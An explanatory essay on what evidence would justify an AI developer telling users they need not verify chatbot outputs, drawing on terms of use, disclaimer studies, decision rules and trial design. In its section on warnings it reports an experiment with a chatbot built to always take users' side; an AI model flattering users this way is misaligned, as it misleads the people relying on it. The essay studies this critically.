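# What evidence should justify an AI developer telling users they no longer need to verify outputs

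## What a developer claims by dropping the advice to check

Verification advice is an AI developer's notice to users that its system's outputs may be wrong and that they should check them. Nearly every company that offers a chatbot to the public gives this advice, because the large language models behind chatbots (programs that learn from huge bodies of text how to produce new text) can write a false statement as fluently as a true one. But models have become more accurate and checking takes time, so a developer may want to drop the advice for some kinds of question. Dropping it means openly telling users that they don't need to routinely check outputs of a named kind. Outside AI, makers of continuous glucose monitors, worn sensors that estimate blood sugar, once told users to confirm a reading with a fingerstick blood test before taking insulin, and later won permission to withdraw that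 instruction. To work out what evidence an AI developer would need for a similar step, it helps to know exactly what the developer would be claiming.

### What developers now tell users

Developers give this advice most fully in their terms of use, the contract that a user accepts by using the service. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), people who use ChatGPT "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" before they use or share it, with human review where appropriate. They should not treat it as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI attributes the risk of error to the "probabilistic nature of machine learning". In its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Anthropic more bluntly tells users of its chatbot Claude not to rely on outputs "without independently confirming their accuracy". It adds that wrong outputs can look accurate "because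 of their level of detail or specificity". xAI, which makes Grok, warns against relying on its output as the truth, according to TechDaily's *AI Companies Warn Users Not to Rely on AI Outputs*. ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini have also shown a one-line reminder near the text box that the chatbot can make mistakes and that its answers need checking.

Apart from a few banned uses, the duty to check in these contracts does not vary with the question. A Claude user who asks for the capital of France has the same duty to confirm the answer as one who asks whether two medicines interact. Nor do the companies attach an error rate to the advice, so it gives users no help in deciding where their effort would do most good. (Whether such notices change what people do is a separate, empirical matter.)

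Microsoft's terms for its assistant Copilot show how a warning can remain after the product it described has changed. When Microsoft first opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to people on a waiting list, it stated in the *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms* that the service was "for entertainment purposes" and that users should not turn to it "for advice of any kind". In the Copilot terms that took effect on October 24, 2025, Microsoft (2025) narrowed "advice of any kind" to "important advice" but strengthened the label to "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." By then the same document included rules for shopping through Copilot and for tasks that Copilot carries out on a user's behalf. In it, Microsoft also told users to "check the information you get from Copilot before you make decisions or act", which is inconsistent with calling the product only entertainment.

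Reddit users spotted the line, and Microsoft responded to the resulting ridicule in April 2026. It called the phrase "legacy language" from the Bing period, "no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today", and promised to change it in the next update, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft denies Copilot is only for entertainment purpose* (2026). Microsoft's consumer terms of September 30, 2026, archived in ConductAtlas' *Microsoft Copilot Terms of Service*, prohibit users from letting the company's AI services make decisions with a consequential impact on someone's legal position, finances, job opportunities or human rights "without appropriate human oversight".

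Microsoft said it made the change because Copilot had evolved and the label no longer matched how people used the product. The company did not cite accuracy as a reason, give an error rate for Copilot, or tell users to stop checking its outputs.

### Four acts that look alike

A developer can do any of four things with its advice to check outputs, and each commits it to something different. An outsider who sees a warning shrink or disappear may therefore be wrong to assume that the developer now vouches for its product.

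- Removing a notice silently: the warning disappears from the screen or from the model's answers, and the developer makes no statement about it. Since it has claimed nothing, nobody can hold a claim against the evidence.
- Publishing an accuracy figure: the developer reports, say, that a model answered 98% of a set of test questions correctly. This is a claim about past performance on those questions. Users still have to judge whether 98% is good enough for them and whether their own questions resemble the ones in the test.
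- Dropping the advice: the developer states that outputs of a named kind need no routine check. This is a recommendation about conduct. It can be sound at 98% accuracy for one kind of question and reckless at 99.9% for another.
- Guaranteeing the output: the developer promises that the output is right, or that it will make good the loss if not. A guarantee moves the cost of errors without making them rarer, and a company could guarantee rather poor outputs if it charged enough to cover the claims, as an insurer does.

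A developer could drop the advice to check without guaranteeing anything. OpenAI and Anthropic currently disclaim any warranty of accuracy, and telling users they don't need to check postage prices, for example, would not by itself be a promise that every price is correct.

The best-documented case of silent removal comes from medicine. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) compared models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek had released between 2022 and 2025. They asked the language models 500 medical questions drawn from common web searches, 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. They gave the models that can interpret images 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images, each with a plain question such as "What does my chest X-ray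 mean?" They submitted every item three times because a model's answers vary from run to run.

The researchers counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly warned that the model has no medical licence and that users should not substitute its answer for a professional's advice. A suggestion to see a doctor did not count. They searched for phrases such as "I am an AI" and also reviewed answers by hand.

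On that definition, disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers to medical questions from the 2022 model, 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none. The 2022 figure is less reliable than the trend because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which attached disclaimers to 80.7% of answers on mental health but only 0.3% of answers on medicines. For images, Sharma and colleagues report a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but these figures should also be read with care. By their own breakdown, Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four image models from 2025, still attached disclaimers to 68.8% of chest X-rays and about 26% of the other images. A plain average over the four models would be roughly 10%.

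Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) used a different measure in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* and found far more caution. In July 2025, they gave four models 227 messages that patients had written to online doctors about undiagnosed symptoms. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the patient should consult a professional. Grok 3, which was in both studies, never gave a disclaimer in the first, but 89% of its answers in the second contained an explicit or urgent referral to a doctor. So a model can stop describing its own limits and still refer people to someone who can check.

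Differences in definition do not explain all of the variation in disclaimer rates. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* uses a definition close to that of Sharma and colleagues, and reports that GPT-4o attached a disclaimer to 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports that newer models, among them ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, gave health disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers about low back pain and in 28% of answers about images. The exact percentages in the Sharma study are therefore specific to its prompts and its definition.

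Even so, the decline in disclaimers that Sharma and colleagues measured is a good example of a warning disappearing without any claim that users can stop checking. They could not determine which design changes had caused the decline, because the companies do not publish how their models' safety features work. Among the image models, the more accurate ones gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). This fits a deliberate judgement that better models need fewer warnings, but it fits an unintended side effect of training equally well. OpenAI's 2026 terms still require users to evaluate every output, though GPT-4.5's medical answers had stopped including a reminder to do so.

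### Error rate, severity, detectability and the upper confidence bound

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about the price of posting a letter or parcel within one country. Its developer picks 300 of users' questions at random, checks the answers against the postal service's price list, and finds three wrong.

Postage questions form a domain, which is a set of questions or tasks described clearly enough for a user to tell whether a request falls inside it. The error rate is the share of outputs in the domain that are wrong by a stated standard. In this sample it is 3 in 300, or 1%. The standard determines, for example, whether a correct price for a parcel size the user did not ask about counts as an error.

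The developer found errors in 1% of the 300 sampled outputs, but the true error rate could be higher, because a random sample can contain fewer errors than average by chance. The upper confidence bound is the highest error rate still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence, usually 95%. Here it is about 2.6%, because if the true rate were any higher, a random sample of 300 would contain three or fewer errors less than one time in twenty.

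Severity is how much harm an error does if someone acts on it. It can vary widely within a single domain. Most postage errors waste a little money or get a letter returned, but the same error does much more harm if the letter is a job application with a deadline. Detectability is the chance that an ordinary check catches an error before it does harm, and it depends on the check. A user who opens the price list will catch nearly every wrong price, while one who rereads the answer and asks whether it sounds right will catch almost none, because a wrong price looks just like a right one.

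Suppose 10,000 people ask about postage, all of them check the answer, and checking catches nine errors in ten. At an error rate of 1%, the chatbot gives 100 wrong answers, and 10 go uncaught. If everyone stops checking, all 100 go uncaught. At the upper bound of 2.6%, the uncaught errors rise from 26 to 260. Dropping the advice would therefore save 10,000 people a check but add 90 uncaught errors, and perhaps as many as 234. That may be a fair exchange for postage, but it would be alarming for doses of a blood thinner.

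### Who does the checking

Users, developers, third parties and software can all check a model's outputs. The developer can test the model before release and sample its answers afterwards. An outside evaluator can run its own tests, and a pharmacist can review a prescription that software has drafted. A compiler rejects faulty code, a program can compare a quoted postage price with the official table, and a second model can review an answer before the user sees it.

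Dropping the advice ends only the user's routine check. Users will still question an obviously odd result, such as a price of zero for a ten-kilogram parcel. If a machine check runs before the answer appears, it is part of the product, and the developer should measure the error rate after that check. If users have to run the machine check themselves, they are still verifying.

The remaining checks may need to be stronger, because users who verify outputs also help the developer find errors. Microsoft, for example, asks people to report anything wrong they see in a Copilot answer. Users who stop checking will report fewer errors, and a developer that counted only complaints could mistake the drop for improvement.

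### The claim in full

A developer that stops advising users to check outputs is claiming that, for this version, these requests and these users, acting on unchecked outputs is acceptable. The developer needs evidence for almost every part of that claim.

- "This version": test results describe the model that took the test. The developer has to show that users now reach the same model, with the same instructions and tools, or one that behaves alike. A product name is not enough. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, the May 2024 release of GPT-4o attached disclaimers to 11.7% of mammograms, the August release to 1.7% and the November release to none.
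- "These requests": the test questions have to resemble what people ask in the domain, and users have to be able to see where the domain ends. A question about the price of a two-kilogram parcel is plainly inside the postage domain. Whether one may post a lithium battery is a question about safety rules, and users need to know that the statement does not cover it.
- "These users": the people in the evidence must resemble the people who will rely on the statement, in how they phrase a question and in what they know. A test with careful testers who always state the weight and size of the parcel reveals little about customers who leave them out.
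- "Acting on": severity depends on what people do with an answer, so the developer needs evidence about the uses to which they put it, including the rare ones with high stakes.
- "The output": a correct price may arrive with a wrong delivery time attached. Either the tests cover the whole answer or the statement has to name the part that users may take as it stands.
- "Unchecked": the developer needs the error rate of answers as users receive them, before any human corrects them. It also needs an estimate of how many errors users' own checks now catch, since those are the errors that will start to get through.
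- "Acceptable": no test can supply this word. Someone has to decide how many errors, of what severity, are tolerable in exchange for the effort saved, and to fix that limit before the results come in. The evidence can then show whether the upper confidence bound falls below the limit. It cannot show that the limit was the right one, and the developer, who gains when people use the product more freely, is not an obvious choice to set it alone.

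## When a check is worth making, and what checks catch

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on how it compares with what would happen if people kept checking. Checks take time, miss some errors and occasionally replace a right answer with a wrong one. A simple rule combines these effects, and experiments with doctors, students and members of the public provide rough values for it.

### The decision rule

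Let *p* be the error rate, *d* the detectability of errors (the chance that a check catches one), *L* the loss when someone acts on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of checking, which is mostly time. Checkers make mistakes too, so let *f* be the chance that a checker overturns an answer that was right. If the checker's mistakes cost as much as the model's, checking pays when

*pdL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fL*

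The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. An output is wrong with probability *p*, the check catches the error with probability *d*, and catching it saves *L*. The right side is the cost of the check plus the average loss it causes. An output is right with probability 1 − *p*, and the checker then spoils it with probability *f*.

Suppose a system gets one answer in a thousand wrong (*p* = 0.1%), and a checker catches every error and never overturns a right answer. If a wrong answer costs $1,000, each check saves $1 on average, so a person whose time is worth $30 an hour should spend no more than two minutes on it. If a wrong answer costs $100,000, each check saves $100 on average, and the same person could sensibly spend more than three hours on it. The same accuracy can therefore justify dropping the advice to verify for one decision and keeping it for another. Nobody knows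 *p* exactly, so a cautious developer would use its upper confidence bound, which can be several times the measured rate after a small test.

Real checkers make mistakes. The table shows what happens to 10,000 outputs when a checker catches half the errors and overturns 1% of the right answers.

| Error rate | Wrong answers before the check | Wrong answers after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 590 |
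| 2% | 200 | 198 |
| 1% | 100 | 149 |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 105 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, the checker removes five errors and introduces about a hundred, so checking does harm even when *c* is zero. In that case, *L* cancels from both sides and checking helps only if *p* is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is 0.01/0.51, or about 2%. Higher stakes don't change this, because the loss from spoiled answers rises as fast as the loss from missed errors. A checker who catches half of the errors would have to overturn fewer than one right answer in 2,000 to be useful at a 0.1% error rate.

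The 2% threshold applies only if overturning a right answer is as harmful as accepting a wrong one, which is often not the case. Someone who doubts a correct dose may only make a needless call to a pharmacist. If overturning a right answer does a tenth as much harm, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. The method of checking also matters. A person who looks up a postage price in the official list will almost never overturn a right answer, while a person who judges whether a diagnosis sounds plausible may do so fairly often.

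### What people catch in experiments

Most experiments on people working with AI do not measure *d* and *f* separately, but they show whether human involvement helps overall. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a user does when reviewing an output.

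The differences here are in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever partner was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

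One research team ran two tasks that illustrate the difference, using the same interface and the same pool of participants. The AI was right 73% of the time on each. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. When identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. These figures put limits on *d* and *f*. On the reviews, participants must have overturned at least 5% of the AI's right answers, even if they corrected none of its errors. On the birds, they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it.

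Results varied widely between experiments, all of which predate current models. About 85% of the results concerned choices from a fixed set of options. When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the human-AI combination did slightly better than either alone, though that gain (0.19) could be due to chance. The findings are therefore more relevant to a user who accepts or rejects a diagnosis than to one who edits a chatbot's draft.

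*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

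The gap between 76% and 92% may reflect how GPT-4 was used, not just doctors overruling its better diagnoses. The doctors with access to GPT-4 had to decide what to ask it rather than review finished answers, and nine of the 25 had used such a chatbot at most once. For the solo runs, the researchers refined their own prompt and gave GPT-4 the full case. The trial shows that these doctors gained little from using the chatbot, but it doesn't show how well they would have caught its errors.

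Members of the public can do much worse with a model's help than the model does alone. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, describe a randomised study by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people, some of whom had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, worked on ten medical scenarios. Tested alone, the models identified relevant conditions 94.9% of the time. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using its ordinary resources. The gap was smaller for choosing what to do next, such as going to hospital, where the models scored 56.3% alone and their users less than 44.2%. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the interaction itself can cause such a gap. A developer therefore can't assume that users will face the same error rate as the model shows on complete, well-written test cases.

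The most direct way to study whether people notice errors is to plant some. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, researchers gave six fictitious cases to 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The physicians could consult ChatGPT, whose suggestions were error-free for one group and contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for the other. About 70% consulted it, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Medical knowledge and AI training did not prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate scrutiny. Solan (2026), in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*, describes a similar trial with junior medical students. Wrong AI explanations lowered their accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly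 improve it compared with no explanation.

Giving people a search engine alongside the chatbot doesn't solve the problem either. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people who had both still relied on the chatbot when it was wrong, especially if they already trusted chatbots. Whether they thought the question was hard for the chatbot also predicted their reliance on it.

Other research is more favorable to human involvement. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, in a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses across over 2,100 written cases, groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either people or models alone. People and models made systematically different errors, which cancelled out when the researchers combined their diagnoses. That benefit depends on the human opinion being at least partly independent.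 Doctors can give an independent opinion if they form a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but users mostly can't if they read a fluent answer and then ask whether it seems right.

Newer systems have widened the gap between AI and unaided doctors. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of their diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which uses a simulated panel of experts to decide what to ask and which tests to order (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). This step-by-step process is closer to medical practice than most earlier tests, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues criticized in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) for relying on static case descriptions and multiple-choice questions. The system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians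 found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

Microsoft compared its system, MAI-DxO, with individual doctors, not with doctors who check the system's answers. The system got 17% of the complex cases wrong. If a reviewing doctor corrected 30% of those errors and overturned 5% of the right diagnoses, accuracy would rise from 83% to about 84%. If the doctor overturned 10% instead, it would fall to about 80%. A doctor who solves only 36% of such cases alone could plausibly raise or lower accuracy. Microsoft plans a hospital study, but as EconoTimes describes it, researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. Unless the study also includes doctors who review the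 system's answers, it won't show whether their review improves accuracy either.

### Whether warnings make people check

If advice to check had no effect on behaviour, users would catch just as many errors without it. The evidence suggests that the effect is weak, though few studies have measured checking itself. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, verifying it and relying on it, since a person can doubt an answer and still use it. All 18 studies they tabulate examined reliance, but only six examined verification. They conclude that general warnings, which are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, have the weakest and most mixed effects.

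Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases, each written to fit either of two diagnoses, and chose a diagnosis for each. The student then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Some students saw the warning with the feedback and some did not. The warning made no detectable difference to how much they followed the advice. But because the cases were ambiguous by design, the trial measured how much students deferred to ChatGPT, not how well they found errors.

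A warning can also make people more cautious without making them more discerning. In an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), which Blanchard and colleagues review, 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with a chatbot's advice. A permanent disclaimer reduced overreliance on wrong advice in some conditions but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. If people reject more wrong answers and more right ones, both *d* and *f* rise, which can be a net loss when the system is accurate.

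Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust in it slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not reliably change people's willingness to repair the relationship or their belief that they were in the right, though the confidence intervals allow for a small effect on that belief. The result is only suggestive for factual questions, which, unlike personal conflicts, often have answers people can look up.

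People seem to benefit when the product itself offers a check. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people put a health question to a chatbot that gave them false information. A small warning icon alone did not reduce their trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the answer, which nearly half did when clicking was optional. Those who chose to click may have been more sceptical to begin with, but the finding still suggests that offering an easy check does more than reminding people to find one.

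These experiments all differ somewhat from everyday use. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that earlier studies do not directly test whether trust reduces checking in ordinary chatbot conversations, where people can rephrase a question or look something up at any time. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises a further problem, that blanket notices often use the same standard wording for many different types of response.

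More specific advice may work better. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people detect its errors. If a developer dropped the advice to check outputs in safe domains, the remaining advice would be more informative, and users might take it more seriously. This is a reasonable hope, but none of the studies in the review varied the subject matter to see whether people check some kinds of content more than others.

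### The argument from real checking

These findings support an argument for dropping the advice in some domains even though the AI still makes mistakes there:

1. The purpose of the advice is to reduce the harm that wrong outputs do.
2. It can do this only through the checks that people really make, with the skill they really have.
3. In the domain in question, people who act on outputs without checking come to no more harm than people who receive the advice and check as they normally do.
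4. Checking costs people time and effort.
5. The advice has no other benefit that outweighs this cost.
6. Therefore the developer should drop the advice in that domain.

Premise 1 leaves out that a notice may also protect the company from lawsuits, but that protection gives users no reason to want the notice. The research on human performance matters because of Premise 2. A developer that compared its system with an ideal reviewer would keep advising users to verify outputs for the sake of checks that almost nobody makes.

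The weakness of the argument is that poor checking makes premise 3 easy to satisfy. Imagine a chatbot that gets a fifth of its legal answers wrong and whose users all ignore the notice. People who receive the advice will do just as badly as people who don't, so premise 3 holds. That would be a good reason to replace the notice, but not to tell people that the answers need no check. The argument therefore needs two more conditions. The rate of uncaught errors must be below an absolute limit, and there must be no better check, such as a link to a reliable source, that would prevent enough harm to be worthwhile.

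An average across all users can also hide a loss to careful ones. Suppose that 10% of users check and catch 90% of the errors they meet, while the rest never check. Of every 100 errors, 91 now get through. If dropping the advice persuaded everyone to stop checking, all 100 would get through. Uncaught errors would rise by about 10% overall, but tenfold for the careful users, from one to ten. These users are the most likely to have had a reason to check, perhaps because they had more at stake. A developer should therefore report results separately for people who check now.

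### A trial of unchecked against checked use

Researchers can test Premise 3 with a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that one procedure is worse than another by no more than a margin fixed in advance. Medical researchers use such trials when a new treatment is cheaper or easier than the old one and doesn't have to be more effective.

The researchers would randomly assign users in the domain to two groups. One group would get the product with a statement that its answers need no routine check, and the other would get it with the current advice and check as much or as little as they liked. Graders who did not know which group a case came from would count the wrong answers that people acted on, weighted by severity. Unchecked use would pass if the whole confidence interval for the extra harm in the first group lay below the margin.

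Finding "no significant difference" would not be enough, because a small trial can easily miss a large difference. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than doctors without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points lower to 8 points higher. In a test of whether access to GPT-4 makes doctors worse, this result would have shown non-inferiority with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 3, so researchers who chose the margin after seeing the data could get either verdict.

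The decision rule suggests a margin of *c*/*L*. Ending the check saves *c* per output, so the share of outputs that are wrong and that people act on should rise by no more than that. If a check takes $1 of someone's time and an error costs $1,000, the margin is 0.1 percentage points. If an error costs $100,000, the margin is 0.001 points, or one extra error in 100,000 outputs, which a trial of ordinary size could not detect.

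A trial would favour unchecked use if participants cared only about the fee and hardly checked, because the two groups would then look the same whether or not checking helps. Researchers could plant known errors in simulated cases and confirm that the group advised to check catches some of them. Participants should also write their own questions, because in Bean's study people using the models were much less accurate than the models alone. A third group, using the best available checking tool, would show whether the real choice is between unchecked use and a better check.

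### Objections to the argument

Some wrong answers contain nothing that a reader could recognise as false. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes a scenario from Bean's study in which the chatbot told a user who reported "the worst headache I've ever had" to go to the emergency room at once. Another user described the same situation without that phrase, and the chatbot told them to take aspirin and stay home, although the condition was life-threatening. The second user could not have found the error by rereading the answer, because the chatbot had failed to ask how bad the headache was.

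Omissions like this weaken the case for asking users to reread answers, since rereading would catch almost none of the resulting errors. They also weaken the developer's evidence, because graders who see only the user's message and the reply may mark the reply as correct, making the measured error rate too low. A user who calls a nurse instead of rereading may well mention how bad the pain is. Where the right answer depends on facts that users might leave out, graders need to know all the facts, and the trial also has to compare unchecked use with getting a second opinion from someone like the nurse.

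The calculation also changes when a wrong answer could harm third parties. Suppose a caterer asks a chatbot whether a sauce contains nuts. A wrong answer might cost the business $500 in refunds but do $500,000 worth of harm to a guest with an allergy. At an error rate of 0.1%, the expected loss from not checking is 50 cents for the caterer and $500 for the guest, so the caterer has little financial reason to make a check that the guest has a strong reason to want. Counting everyone's losses in *L* corrects the arithmetic, but the guest could still object that they never saw the developer's statement and never agreed to the risk. A developer might therefore reasonably keep advising users to check outputs in uses that mainly endanger other people.

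Checking may also keep people good at a task. In a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues cite, people with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own ability reported more. This correlation between self-reports doesn't show that anyone lost a skill. An hour-long trial is too short to show that, so a developer would need to follow people for months or years. The risk matters little for postage prices, which take hardly any skill to check, but much more for trainee doctors, who will need their own judgement when the system fails. But regular practice without AI would probably preserve that judgement better than half-hearted checks of thousands of mostly correct answers.

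The most serious objection concerns errors that reach many people at once. A thousand pharmacists who each make a mistake in 0.1% of their answers will mostly make different mistakes on different days. A model with the same error rate may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks a particular question. Both produce about 1,000 errors in a million answers, but the loss per error is larger when the errors coincide. If 1,000 people take the same wrong dose in the same week, they may overwhelm hospitals that could have treated scattered cases. Checking is also worth more when errors repeat, because one user who catches and reports an error can protect everyone who asks later. That benefit disappears when people stop checking. The developer can employ people to check a sample of answers so that users don't have to check every one, but it still needs a stricter limit on errors that could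 repeat across many users than on isolated ones.

The argument is therefore strongest in domains such as postage, where graders can tell whether an answer is complete, the harm falls mainly on the user, and there is little skill to lose. For medical advice to the public, each objection has some force.

### Why higher stakes call for stronger evidence

A developer must also decide how sure it has to be before it acts. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we would want much more confidence that a drug is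 free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who will act on it. A developer does something similar when it publishes an accuracy figure. But when it tells users they don't need to check, it is recommending a course of action, so it can't use Jeffrey's reply to avoid weighing the consequences of a mistake.

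Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) to choices that scientists make before they reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, pathologists studying the toxic chemical dioxin had to decide whether ambiguous slides of rat liver showed tumours. People who grade AI outputs face similar choices. If they count borderline answers as correct, they lower the measured error rate and make it more likely that the developer will prematurely drop its advice to check outputs. Douglas held that values may help settle how much evidence is enough but must not replace evidence. A developer may therefore require less evidence where errors do little harm, but its wish to drop the advice is not evidence that the error rate is low.

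A short calculation shows how much the stakes matter. Let *q* be the probability, given the evidence, that the claim is false and checking is still worthwhile. Let *B* be the benefit of dropping the advice if the claim is true, and *H* the net harm if it is false. Dropping the advice pays on average when *q* is less than *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm would be ten times the benefit, the developer can accept a 9% chance of being wrong. If it would be a thousand times the benefit, the chance has to be below 0.1%. The usual 95% confidence level is a convention, and no single level can suit both postage and blood thinners. (A confidence level is also not quite the same thing as the probability that a claim is true, though both have to rise with the stakes.)

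If the answers are already good enough, continuing to advise verification wastes users' time, and those who check badly will replace right answers with wrong ones. A wrong postage price usually means a returned letter, so a developer that waited for near-certainty before dropping the advice would probably waste more of its users' time than the extra evidence could save them.

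## How many trials it takes to show that errors are rare

Once a developer has set a maximum error rate, its ability to show that a system meets that limit depends mainly on how many answers it grades. Even a system that never makes mistakes needs a long test, because a short test can't distinguish it from a system that makes occasional mistakes.

### The bound after a test without errors

Call each graded answer a trial. Suppose the error rate is *p* and a tester draws *n* questions at random from the domain, each independently of the others. Each answer is right with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the error rate at which a perfect score would happen just 5% of the time:

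(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Taking logarithms simplifies the bound to about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 right answers in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials can't show that.

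If there are errors in the test, the bound is the value of *p* at which that many errors or fewer would occur 5% of the time. It rises to about 4.7/*n* with one error, 6.3/*n* with two and 7.8/*n* with three. The 2.6% for the postage chatbot came from the three-error bound. The table gives the approximate number of trials needed to show that the error rate is below a chosen limit.

| Limit on the error rate | Trials with no errors | Trials with one error | Trials with two errors |
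|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A system whose error rate is below the limit can still fail a test of the minimum length. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the system must answer 3,000 questions without an error. A system whose true error rate is half the limit will pass only 22% of the time, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit will pass 74% of the time. If the test has 6,300 questions and allows up to two errors, those chances rise to 39% and 97%, while a system at the limit still passes only 5% of the time. A developer with an accurate system therefore has good reason to run a longer test.

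### What 49 right answers out of 50 show

An impressive score can still leave a high upper bound on the error rate. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. Each would typically take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to write and run programs, got 49 right.

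One error in 50 trials gives an upper confidence bound of about 9% on the error rate. Even a perfect score would have given a bound of almost 6%. The result is strong evidence that the model can do this kind of physics, but weak evidence about how often a physicist who used its answers unchecked would go wrong. Without web search, the same model got 46 right, which gives a bound of about 17%. Chandra and colleagues ran the full set only once for each system in each condition, and they attribute such small differences to chance.

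The 9% figure also depends on treating the 50 problems as a random sample, which they were not. The organisers invited experts they knew and asked for problems with answers that are easy to verify but hard to guess, which some fields produce more of than others. The one problem that GPT-6 Astra missed, which no other system solved either, was also unusual. The task was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and the solution relied partly on a loose reading of the question. The error rate would be much higher than 2% for a physicist whose work consists of such puzzles, and might be lower for one who never encounters them.

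### What breaks the formula

The formula holds only if the trials are independent random draws from the domain, the tester grades them correctly, and nobody changes the rules after seeing the results. In practice, most violations of these conditions make the bound too low.

Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. *TheoPhysEval* includes a set of linked problems about the electronic structure of materials. GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in this set that spoiled its later answers. Largely for that reason, it scored 21 out of 50 with web search and 26 without. One correct step in a linked set can just as easily lead to a run of right answers.

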